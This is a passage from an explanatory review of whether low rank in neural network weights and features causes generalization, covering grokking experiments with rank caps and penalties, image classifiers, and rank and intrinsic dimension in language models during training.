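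With a rank cap of 32, grokking took a third as long as with the single matrix, but 2.5 times as long as with the factorized control. The whole speed-up therefore comes from the factorization, and the cap reduces it. The same pattern appeared for multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. With caps of 16 and 8, none of the MLPs grokked within 100,000 steps.

In the factorized control, effective rank rose for more than a thousand steps before the networks generalized. It dropped to 76.9 around step 333, climbed to 106.3 by the onset of generalization, and then fell to about 91 by step 8,000.

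The capped MLPs also show that this architecture can learn addition at a much lower rank than unrestricted training produces. With a cap of 32, the first layer ended at an effective rank of 29.5 and the network still reached 99.5 percent test accuracy. Each frequency takes four directions, so a rank of 32 has room for eight frequencies, whereas the unrestricted MLPs spread their weights over most of the 48 available.

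### Capping transformers

The transformer is a better test of whether low rank helps, because its finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the matrix that feeds the MLP block and about 8 in the embedding table. Most of Mehendale and Chopra's rank caps are high enough to allow that solution. They trained five seeds at each setting.

| Factorized matrix | Cap on rank | Runs that grokked | Average onset of those runs | Average final test accuracy |
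|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the MLP block | None | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6 percent |
| Input to the MLP block | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4 percent |
| Input to the MLP block | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5 percent |
| Input to the MLP block | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5 percent |
| Input to the MLP block | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6 percent |
| Embedding table | None | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100 percent |
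| Embedding table | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8 percent |
| Embedding table | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1 percent |
| Embedding table | 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9 percent |
| Embedding table | 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7 percent |

Capping the rank of the MLP block's input at 32 barely changed when grokking began, while tighter caps delayed or prevented it. Capping the rank of the embedding table did more harm, and 15 of the 20 runs with that cap failed to grok.

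The average onsets leave out the runs that failed, which makes tight caps look better than they are. A cap of 24 on the embedding table seems to bring the onset forward by about 1,700 steps, but that average omits one failed run. If we count that run as grokking at step 25,000, when training normally stopped, the average becomes 18,050, the same as the control. The run's true onset would have been later than that step, if it came at all.

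With only five seeds per setting and onsets that varied widely between seeds, the 250-step difference for the cap of 32 has a margin of error of roughly 7,000 steps. The experiment therefore rules out a very large speed-up but not a moderate one. Chance probably also explains why the embedding table did worse with a cap of 32 than with 24, since the looser cap allows every matrix that the tighter one does.

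The failures may have occurred because training needs more directions than the final solution uses, not because low rank itself prevents generalization. Memorizing transformers needed between 23 and 38 directions of the embedding table to reproduce their outputs, so a cap of 16 leaves enough directions for the finished rule but too few for what the network normally does before finding it.

Whatever the cap, the capped matrix ended with an effective rank between 8 and 12, as did the matching matrix in the factorized control. This includes the ten runs with the embedding table capped at 16 or 8, none of which grokked. These runs are hard to distinguish by the effective rank of the embedding table from the control runs, which all learned the rule.

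### A penalty on the nuclear norm

A penalty lowers rank without splitting the matrix, so it avoids the problem with factorization. Mehendale and Chopra added the nuclear norm of the MLP's first layer, multiplied by a small coefficient λ, to the loss from step 0. With λ = 10⁻⁷, the effective rank had fallen to 78.5 by step 11,500, compared with 115.9 without the penalty. This penalty delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Penalties a third as strong or weaker barely changed the onset.

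The early compression did not last. By the end of training, the effective rank of the penalized networks had risen to 100.7, slightly below the 104.9 of the unpenalized ones. With λ = 3 × 10⁻⁷, the first layer collapsed to an effective rank of 1.2 and the network learned nothing, with test accuracy at chance.

The MLP's usual solution needs most of its directions, so pressure towards low rank pushes the MLP away from that solution. For this reason, Mehendale and Chopra treat these delays as weaker evidence than the transformer results. The penalty also shrinks the weights overall, which could itself delay learning. Separating the two effects would require a control penalty that shrinks the weights by the same amount without favouring low rank.

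Another complication is that the smallest nuclear norm doesn't always come with the lowest rank. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 by 2 matrix and have to fill in the fourth:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x), where x is unknown, has rank 1 only if x = 4. Its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, is then 5. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 4, at x = 1, where the singular values are 3 and 1 and the rank is 2. If the true matrix has rank 1, minimizing the nuclear norm therefore gives the wrong answer. With more known entries, a nuclear-norm penalty can recover a low-rank matrix, but its success depends on the data as well as on the target being low-rank.

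### Extra linear layers in image classifiers

Huh and colleagues found that image classifiers improved when each layer's weight matrix was replaced with a product of several matrices, a change that favours low rank. There is no nonlinearity between these matrices, so the expanded network can represent the same functions as the original, and any difference in accuracy must come from training. They used a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and compared the expansion with explicit penalties. The table shows changes in test accuracy, in percentage points, from baselines of 86.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57.0 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

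| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two matrices per layer | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Four matrices per layer | +2.1 | +6.5 |
| Eight matrices per layer | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| Penalty on effective rank | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Penalty on the nuclear norm | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Penalty on stable rank | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | +0.5 | +3.0 |

(The paper's text gives gains of 2.8 and 6.3 points for four matrices, but its tables list those figures for two matrices combined with a penalty on absolute weights.)

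With four matrices per layer, the expansion removed about 16 percent of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 15 percent on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, the gains from two matrices per layer shrank as the original network got deeper, from 1.8 points for the 8-layer AlexNet to 0.9 for a 10-layer ResNet and 0.4 for an 18-layer ResNet. Networks with 34 or more layers did worse when expanded. Huh and colleagues conclude that too many layers can push rank too low, and that the bias toward low rank helps only when the function to be learned is itself low-rank.

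The expanded network trained on CIFAR-100 had features of lower rank, but this doesn't show that low rank caused the gain. Adding matrices also changes the updates, an effect that Mehendale and Chopra's control was designed to isolate, and Huh and colleagues had no expanded network whose rank stayed high. They did tune the learning rate separately for each configuration, which makes it less likely that the gain came from faster training alone.

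Huh and colleagues tested the effect of rank more directly with penalties, which helped much less than the extra layers. The penalty on effective rank had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, the penalty on absolute weights, which favours sparse weights instead of low rank, beat every rank penalty in the table. Huh and colleagues suggest that the extra layers combine the biases of the architecture and gradient descent, which a penalty may not reproduce.

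Starting from low rank didn't help either. In the same classifier, low-rank initial weights lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.2 on CIFAR-100. Huh and colleagues gave shallow linear networks the same low-rank distribution of initial weights as a 32-layer linear network, but the shallow networks still tended to end up with higher-rank features than the deep ones.

### Raising and lowering rank in the same classifier

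In an earlier experiment, reported in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers normally, then lowered or raised their rank during 15 further passes through the data. They lowered it by repeatedly replacing the weights with low-rank approximations and retraining, and raised it by capping the largest singular values at a fixed limit, which makes the spectrum more even.

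They checked the result with the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, which they also call effective rank. By this ratio, both procedures moved rank in the intended direction. The ratio isn't comparable with the entropy-based measure, since for ten equal singular values it is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

| Network and data | Normal training | Lowered rank | Raised rank |
|---|---|---|---|
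| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 percent | 94.4 percent | 93.7 percent |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.1 percent | 72.6 percent | 72.7 percent |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 58.8 percent | 58.1 percent | 58.2 percent |

Lowering the rank reduced test accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and raising it reduced accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Each procedure is a useful control for the other because both disturb a trained network for the same length of time. Low rank did slightly better in the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and there was almost no difference in the other two networks.

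Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make a classifier fail, and the networks with high rank did better. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way withstood 35.6 percent of strong attacks with raised rank and 33.7 percent with lowered rank. But raising the rank of normally trained networks made them more vulnerable to weak attacks. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank plays little or no role in the performance of image classifiers.

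The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The networks had already learned to classify images before anyone changed their rank, so the results show only that a good solution can tolerate a moderate increase or decrease in rank. The experiment didn't test whether pressure towards low rank early in training affects which solution a network finds.

### Grokking without weight decay

Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs grok just as soon without weight decay, the most obvious source of pressure towards low rank, and Gromov's networks learned modular addition by plain gradient descent. If low rank caused grokking, removing the usual pressure towards low rank should prevent or at least delay grokking.

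Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking without weight decay in transformers as well. They used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student had to learn the same operation modulo 107. With distillation, students grokked with or without weight decay, even when trained on only 20 percent of the pairs. The norm of their weights kept growing. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is essential for grokking.

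However, distillation may substitute for weight decay. When Singh and colleagues trained transformers on 30 percent of the pairs without a teacher, only those with weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps. The student also doesn't have to find a rule unaided, because its teacher has already learned one for a closely related task.

Effective rank can fall while weights grow, as it did late in training in Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs without weight decay. Singh and colleagues' result therefore counts against the idea that small weights are necessary, but provides little evidence about low rank.

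Varying the strength of weight decay gives clearer evidence. Mehendale and Chopra did this for MLPs trained with cross-entropy, with five seeds per setting.

| Weight decay | Average onset | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 71.1 |
| 0.03 | 4,500 | 98.7 |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 115.7 |
| 0.3 | Never | 1.0 |

Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made these networks grok more than four times sooner, and they ended with a much higher effective rank. So stronger weight decay doesn't speed up generalization here by pushing the weights towards low rank. At 0.3, the weights shrank almost to zero. The first layer then had the lowest possible effective rank, and test accuracy was 1 percent, the same as guessing.

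### The optimizer can change rank without changing accuracy

A network that has learned the rule can also change effective rank while its answers stay correct. When Mehendale and Chopra continued training grokked MLPs with other optimizers, the optimizer determined whether effective rank rose or fell. Changing only the small constant in the denominator of AdamW's update also changed the effective rank. By step 100,000, it was 117.8 with a constant of 10⁻⁶, 104.8 with the usual 10⁻⁸ and 94.7 with 10⁻⁹.

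Some biases toward low rank persist across optimizers. Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers with five optimizers, including an evolutionary one that doesn't use gradients. They also drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best. Deeper networks had features of lower effective rank with every method. Rank can therefore depend on the architecture, the optimizer or both, and either can affect it even if the network hasn't learned a rule.

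### Sampled networks that generalize at high rank

Researchers can also search for weights that solve the task without training a network in the usual way. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, did this for a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 67. Their sampling method, Wang-Landau Molecular Dynamics, estimates how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They took a network of the most common kind at a given training loss and compared it with one trained by AdamW. Both had the same weight norm and 100 percent test accuracy.

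| Matrix | Trained with AdamW | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Attention queries | 2.2 | 96.8 |
| Attention values | 33.6 | 84.2 |
| Input to the MLP block | 48.1 | 116.1 |
| Output of the MLP block | 33.7 | 116.6 |
| Output layer | 70.7 | 73.3 |

The effective ranks of the sampled network's attention and MLP matrices are close to those of random matrices, which are about 103 for a matrix the size of the query matrix and about 124 for one the size of the MLP block's input matrix. A network that adds perfectly can therefore have almost the same effective ranks as an untrained one. If the sampling is accurate, most solutions at that loss have high rank, and AdamW's bias toward low rank leads it to an unusual one.

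High-rank weights may still contain a low-rank solution. Sampling favours weights with as much random variation as the loss allows, and noise spread over all directions raises the effective rank. Truncating the sampled network's weight matrices would show whether its outputs depend on all those directions. The sampled network also had a higher training loss, equivalent to a typical probability of 69 percent for the right answer, compared with 87 percent for the AdamW network. The comparison includes only one network of each kind.

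Zhang, Chan and colleagues then made both networks memorize 500 random examples while continuing to train them on the original sums. Test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75 percent in the AdamW network but only to about 95 percent in the sampled one. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the sampled network's higher effective rank. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that rank caused the difference.

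After the sampled network memorized the random examples, its effective rank was lower in every matrix. In the MLP block's input matrix, for example, it fell from 116.1 to 83.1. In the AdamW network, the rank of the same matrix fell from 48.1 to 41.4, but the rank of the MLP block's output matrix rose from 33.7 to 44.6. Storing extra answers therefore doesn't always raise a network's rank, and much of the fall here came with a loss of generalization.

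### Cause, consequence or by-product

The experiments differ in how well they separate low rank from the method used to produce it.

| Change | Control | Does the usual solution have low rank? | Effect on generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank caps in transformers | Same factorization at full rank | Yes, about 8 to 13 directions | None, later or absent |
| Rank caps in MLPs | Same factorization at full rank | No | Later or absent |
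| Nuclear-norm penalty in MLPs | No penalty, so weight size also differs | No | Later |
| Extra linear layers in image classifiers | Original network, so the updates also differ | At the output, at most one direction per class | Better in shallower networks |
| Raised and lowered rank in image classifiers | Each other | At the output, at most one direction per class | Almost none |

For modular arithmetic, the evidence suggests that low rank does not cause grokking. The only experiments with a matched control found no benefit from low rank, and both MLPs and transformers can generalize with nearly full-rank weights. In transformers trained with weight decay, rank seems to fall as a result of the switch from memorizing answers to using the rule, because weight decay removes directions that the network no longer uses. In the MLPs, the late fall in rank is a by-product of the optimizer.

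Mehendale and Chopra imposed their caps and penalties from the start of training, so they didn't test whether the fall in rank during the transition helps to complete it. To test this, one could let a transformer memorize, then keep its smaller singular values from shrinking and see whether test accuracy still rises. If it does, the fall in rank isn't needed. Capping the rank just before the transition begins, with a factorized control, would test whether an earlier fall helps.

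In other settings, low rank can help cause generalization, as the jump to rank 1 did in Wang and Jacot's matrix-completion experiment. A preference for low rank helps a network generalize when several solutions fit the data and the right one has the lowest rank, but it can lead the network away from a rule that is simple in some other sense.

Rank may also be a proxy for a broader kind of simplicity. According to Mehendale and Chopra, DeMoss and colleagues (2025) measure complexity during grokking by how far the weights can be compressed, and this measure also falls around the jump in accuracy. Embedding tables that use every frequency equally have a short description without having low rank. A pressure towards shorter descriptions could therefore drive grokking, despite the evidence that rank doesn't.

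## Rank in larger networks and on natural data

For modular addition, the number of key frequencies predicts the rank of the embedding table. Nobody can make a similar prediction for a network that classifies photographs or continues text, because nobody knows in advance what rule it should learn. Researchers can still check whether rank falls as such networks train, and what else changes when it does.

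### Gradual loss of rank in image, speech and language models

Yunis and colleagues tracked the weight matrices of the same four networks they truncated: a CIFAR-10 image classifier, a diffusion model that generates handwritten digits, a speech recognizer, and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They took most training settings from earlier work so that any trend would reflect common practice.

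Effective rank fell in nearly every matrix, by different amounts in different layers. The largest singular values grew faster than the rest. None of the networks went through a sudden change like grokking. The image classifier's rank did change sharply about halfway through training, but Yunis and colleagues think this was probably because the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten at that point.

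They also trained each network with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay lowered the rank further, but too much made the weights collapse. Some networks with very strong decay still performed well at a much lower rank. But the paper does not claim that lower rank means better generalization, because the minimum rank that a given task needs is unknown.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues for the opposite trend, that language models' weights gain rank during training. The two findings need not conflict, because the trend depends on which matrix is measured. The change in the weights since initialization starts at zero, so its rank has to rise at first, even while the full weight matrix loses the high rank of its random start.

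### Features that expand and then contract

The rank of a language model's features doesn't fall steadily during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They fed 15,000 passages of web text to each saved version of a model and collected the last layer's features for the final token. They then measured the effective rank of the covariance matrix of these features, which means squaring the singular values of the centred features before scaling them.

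They found the same three phases in both families and at different model sizes.

| Phase | Effective rank of features | What happens at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | The learning rate rises, and the model repeats itself |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions move closer to the frequencies of short phrases in the training text |
| Contraction | Falls | The match with short phrases levels off or slips, and accuracy on factual questions rises steeply |

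To measure the match with short phrases, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a counting program. The program finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts what followed it there. In 89 percent of cases, that ending was at most five tokens long. The comparison used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy on these questions rose mostly during the contraction.

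This pattern only partly resembles large-scale grokking, with memorization at high rank and generalization at lower rank. Matching phrase frequencies isn't a lookup solution in the sense used for modular addition, because these frequencies also help to predict new text. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during the expansion, when rank was rising, as well as during the contraction.

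The contraction may also have a cause largely unrelated to rules. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small model with linear features. The contraction occurred only when they used cross-entropy loss, some tokens were more common than others, and there were fewer feature dimensions than tokens. With squared error, rank only rose and levelled off. In their mathematical analysis, the training inputs are all perpendicular, so updating one example's features doesn't change the others'. The mechanism they derive, in which strong directions grow faster than weak ones, therefore doesn't require a rule that links different inputs.

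### What later training does to feature rank

Li and colleagues measured feature rank during three training stages that followed pretraining in Tülu 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The rank rose while the model learned to imitate example answers, and again while it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when a program verified its answer, for example to a mathematical problem.

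The reinforcement learning stage made the model more reliable but less varied. On problems from a mathematics competition, where one correct answer was enough to solve a problem, the resulting model beat the earlier version with 16 attempts per problem but did worse with 256. If the model had learned a new general rule, we would expect it to solve more problems even with many attempts. The lower rank is consistent with the model concentrating on fewer kinds of solution, but Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

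Feature rank can also fall because a network forgets. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained a language model further on time series. The effective rank of its features fell moderately for time series but collapsed for text, which the paper interprets as the loss of directions specific to language. The early and late layers of the pretrained model lost rank while the middle layers gained it. In a model that started from random weights, all layers lost rank.

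### Straight directions and curved surfaces

Effective rank counts linear directions, but features can follow a simple curve that bends through many of them. Intrinsic dimension counts how many numbers are needed to specify a point on such a curve or surface. Suppose a single angle sets a point's position on five circles, each in its own plane, and the point moves around each circle at a different speed as the angle changes. The point's path spans ten directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone specifies where the point is.

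Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, estimated intrinsic dimension from distances between features. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a small region of dimension I, this ratio μ satisfies

$$P(\mu\le x)=1-x^{-I}\qquad (x\ge 1).$$

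The median ratio falls as the dimension grows, from 2 on a line to 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimated dimension is the value of I that best fits the observed ratios. Lee and colleagues measured the linear dimension by counting the directions needed to account for 99 percent of the features' variance.

They tested Llama, Mistral and seven sizes of Pythia on artificial sentences of 17 words. Twelve of the words came from lists of 50, such as colours, animals and jobs. In the freest version, the program that wrote the sentences chose all twelve independently. In the others, it chose words in fixed groups of two, three or four, leaving six, four or three independent choices. They also made a copy of each version with the words in every sentence shuffled.

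| Change | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|
| More independent choices | Rises | Rises |
| Words in random order | Falls | Rises |
| Wider model | Hardly changes | Rises in proportion to the width |

Intrinsic dimension was in the tens and linear dimension in the thousands. Lee and colleagues also compressed each dataset with the program gzip, whose output is larger when the wording is less predictable. The correlation between compressed size and linear dimension was between 0.86 and 1 in all of the nine models except two small Pythia models. The correlation between compressed size and intrinsic dimension was never significant. They conclude that linear dimension reflects the variety of the wording, and intrinsic dimension the variety of meaning.

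Effective rank is also a linear measure, so it may behave more like the first of these. If so, a low effective rank in the features could simply mean that the input texts have similar wording. A rule for combining words doesn't keep either dimension low, because it lets a language express more meanings, which a good model has to distinguish.

### Where higher dimension accompanies abstraction

In the middle layers of several language models, a higher intrinsic dimension coincides with more abstract processing. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension layer by layer in five models with 32 layers each. For ordinary text, it rose to a peak and then fell. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 in four of the models, and ran from about layer 17 to layer 23 in the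 fifth. When the words in the text were shuffled, the dimension stayed low in all layers. In Pythia, the peak grew during training.

The researchers trained small classifiers on each layer's features to find out what information the features held. At the peak, the classifiers were less accurate than at earlier layers in predicting a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word, but they had reached about their best accuracy in predicting whether the sentence was grammatical and made sense. The accuracy of classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off at the peak.

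Models whose intrinsic dimension peaked earlier were better at predicting the next token, with a correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the prediction error. Models with a higher peak also tended to have lower error, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance. Both correlations cover 15 pairings of a model with a text collection, drawn from only five models. Even at the peak, intrinsic dimension was in the tens, which is high for that model but far below the 4,096 numbers in each feature vector.

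Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found a similar relationship using recordings of brain activity from people listening to stories. In six language models, layers with higher intrinsic dimension generally predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.88 for brain scans. Linear measures of dimension gave weaker results. When the researchers trained models to predict brain activity directly, both intrinsic dimension and the amount of semantic information rose, though this does not show that one causes the other.

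Intrinsic dimension can also fall as structure becomes clearer in a model's features. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) examined features while models worked through problems that followed the same rules in two vocabularies with no words in common. In the middle layers, intrinsic dimension fell while the features for the two vocabularies became more alike and a classifier could identify the rule more accurately. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues mention earlier work on vision and protein models in which meaning became clearest as dimension fell.

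The choice of inputs may explain part of the disagreement. Random passages from books and websites differ in many aspects of meaning, and a model has to represent those differences to interpret the passages correctly. When many problems share a rule and differ mainly in their words, a model can discard the words and keep the rule, which leaves fewer differences to represent. No study has tested this explanation by giving one model both kinds of input and measuring effective rank the same way for each.

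### Combining the weights with their inputs

A weight matrix can have many strong directions that its inputs never use. The log-alignment ratio takes this into account. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, adapted it from research on how to set learning rates. For a matrix W that takes inputs of n numbers, and a batch of inputs X,

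$$\mathrm{LAR}=\log_n\frac{\|WX\|}{\|W\|\,\|X\|},$$

where each norm is the root mean square of the entries. To see what this measures, write every input in terms of the singular directions v_i of W. The squared length of the output is then the sum of σ_i²(v_i^⊤x)². Let p_i be the share of the squared singular values in direction i, and q_i the share of the inputs' squared length in that direction. The ratio inside the logarithm, squared, equals n² times the sum of p_i q_i, so

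$$\mathrm{LAR}=1+\tfrac12\log_n\sum_i p_i q_i .$$

If the weights and the inputs both spread evenly over the same k directions, the sum is 1/k. We can then recover k as n^{2(1−LAR)}. The table applies this formula to a matrix with n = 128.

| Directions in the weights | Directions in the inputs | LAR | k from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The same 8 | 0.79 | 8 |
| 8 | All 128 | 0.50 | 128 |
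| All 128 | 8 | 0.50 | 128 |

In the last two rows, the outputs lie in only eight directions, yet the formula gives 128. A low log-alignment ratio therefore doesn't show that the computation uses many directions, although a high one does indicate that weights and inputs concentrate on the same directions.

Shehper and Vaswani first measured the output layer of small transformers trained on 12 tasks, including modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. The transformers grokked eight of the tasks. The log-alignment ratio ended above 0.65 (about 30 directions in these transformers) for those eight, and at or below 0.65 for the other four. The same held when the researchers trained on modular addition with different amounts of data, a fairer comparison because the task is the same.

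The ratio also rose in networks that never grokked, so an increase alone is not a sign of a rule. At the end of the runs that grokked, the formula's estimate of k was within about 3 of the number of directions that carried 95 percent of the variance in the layer's inputs. When the networks had only memorized, the estimate was typically off by about 25.

### Overfitting in a model with 3 billion parameters

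Shehper and Vaswani then trained ten larger language models on 2 billion tokens each, five with the optimizer Adam and five with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the singular values of its updates. The models differed in how much distinct text they were trained on. The smallest dataset held 200 million tokens, so training went through it about ten times, while the largest was big enough that no text was repeated. Two of the Adam models and three of the Muon models overfit, meaning that their error on new text started to rise while their training error kept falling.

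The log-alignment ratio of the output layer peaked early at 0.68 to 0.69 in the models with the most data, then declined slowly. It declined faster in models with little data, and did so before their error on new text began to rise. The table shows how much it fell between steps 6,000 and 7,000.

| Distinct text, in tokens | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.0008 | 0.0022 |
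| 800 million | 0.0026 | 0.0058 |
| 400 million | 0.0059 | 0.0141 |
| 200 million | 0.0105 | 0.0129 |

The rank of the same matrix was less informative. Its stable rank was about 15 to 20 whether or not a model overfitted. Effective rank separated the two groups under Muon but hardly at all under Adam. The difference under Adam was almost entirely in the inputs. The strongest singular direction took a growing share of the weights in every model, even while the overfitted models were getting worse on new text. In those models, its share of the inputs fell.

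No single cut-off for the log-alignment ratio works across networks. In models that used the same matrix to read and write tokens, the ratio peaked at 0.56 even with plenty of data, below the 0.65 cut-off that separated the small transformers. Interpreting a decline requires a comparison run that doesn't overfit. Shehper and Vaswani did not test whether preventing the decline would prevent overfitting.

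### Deleting directions from a language model

Truncation results are harder to interpret for language models than for small grokked transformers. Yunis and colleagues' Wikipedia model had nearly the same average error after truncation to half of its singular directions, but average error may change very little when a model loses rare knowledge. If truncation added 5 units of loss to one token in a thousand, the average loss would rise by only 0.005.

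Li and colleagues truncated features instead of weights. They kept or removed the directions with the most variance in fully trained models and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing gives 25 percent.

| Model | Full features | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8 percent | 84.9 percent | 22.5 percent | 31.8 percent |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6 percent | 89.3 percent | 20.2 percent | 32.7 percent |
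| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0 percent | 96.6 percent | 15.5 percent | 30.8 percent |

The ten strongest directions were almost useless for these questions on their own, and removing them barely affected the models' performance. Li and colleagues conclude that language understanding requires the whole set of directions, but they did not try keeping several hundred. Their test supports a weaker conclusion, that it requires more than 50 directions or different ones from those they kept.

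Deleting weak directions from a model's weights can improve its answer to one question and spoil its answer to another, because the strong and weak directions both contribute to the scores of the right and wrong answers.

| | Strong directions (right, wrong) | Weak directions (right, wrong) | Full model | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2.0, 1.8 | −0.1, 0.3 | Wrong | Right |
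| Question B | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.5, 0.0 | Right | Wrong |

The weak directions add noise or a misleading association for question A, but they hold the fact that the model needs for question B. The singular values are the same for both questions, so we can't use them to tell in advance which directions are safe to delete. An improvement after truncation also would not show that the remaining directions contain a rule, because they could just as well contain well-remembered facts.

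### Many rules and many facts in one matrix

A network that only adds modulo 113 has one task, so we can ask what rank its rule needs. A matrix in a language model is used for many tasks. If it was used for a hundred rules, and each needed ten directions that no other rule used, its rank would be 1,000 even though every rule was compact. The rank would be lower if the rules shared directions.

Stored facts also make rank harder to interpret. Suppose a matrix has ten singular values of 10, which carry a frequently used rule, and 1,000 singular values of 0.5, which carry rare facts. Its effective rank is about 728 and its stable rank is 12.5. A reader could not tell from either number that the matrix contains a ten-direction rule and a large store of facts. Keeping only the top ten directions would preserve 80 percent of the sum of the squared singular values but lose every fact.

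Subtracting one direction per fact doesn't correct for this. Rank-one adapters can store hundreds of random sequences, so the number of facts doesn't determine the number of directions used to store them. Facts and rules may also share directions, in which case the singular value decomposition won't separate them.

A researcher can narrow the question by choosing the inputs on which to measure a model's features. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same weights produced lower-dimensional features when the sentences had three independent choices instead of twelve. If the inputs varied only in what a suspected rule should use, the features would show how many directions the model needs for that part of its behaviour. The researcher would still need to compare these inputs with ones that the model can only have memorized, because a narrow set of inputs can give low-dimensional features whether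 the model applies a rule or recalls its answers.
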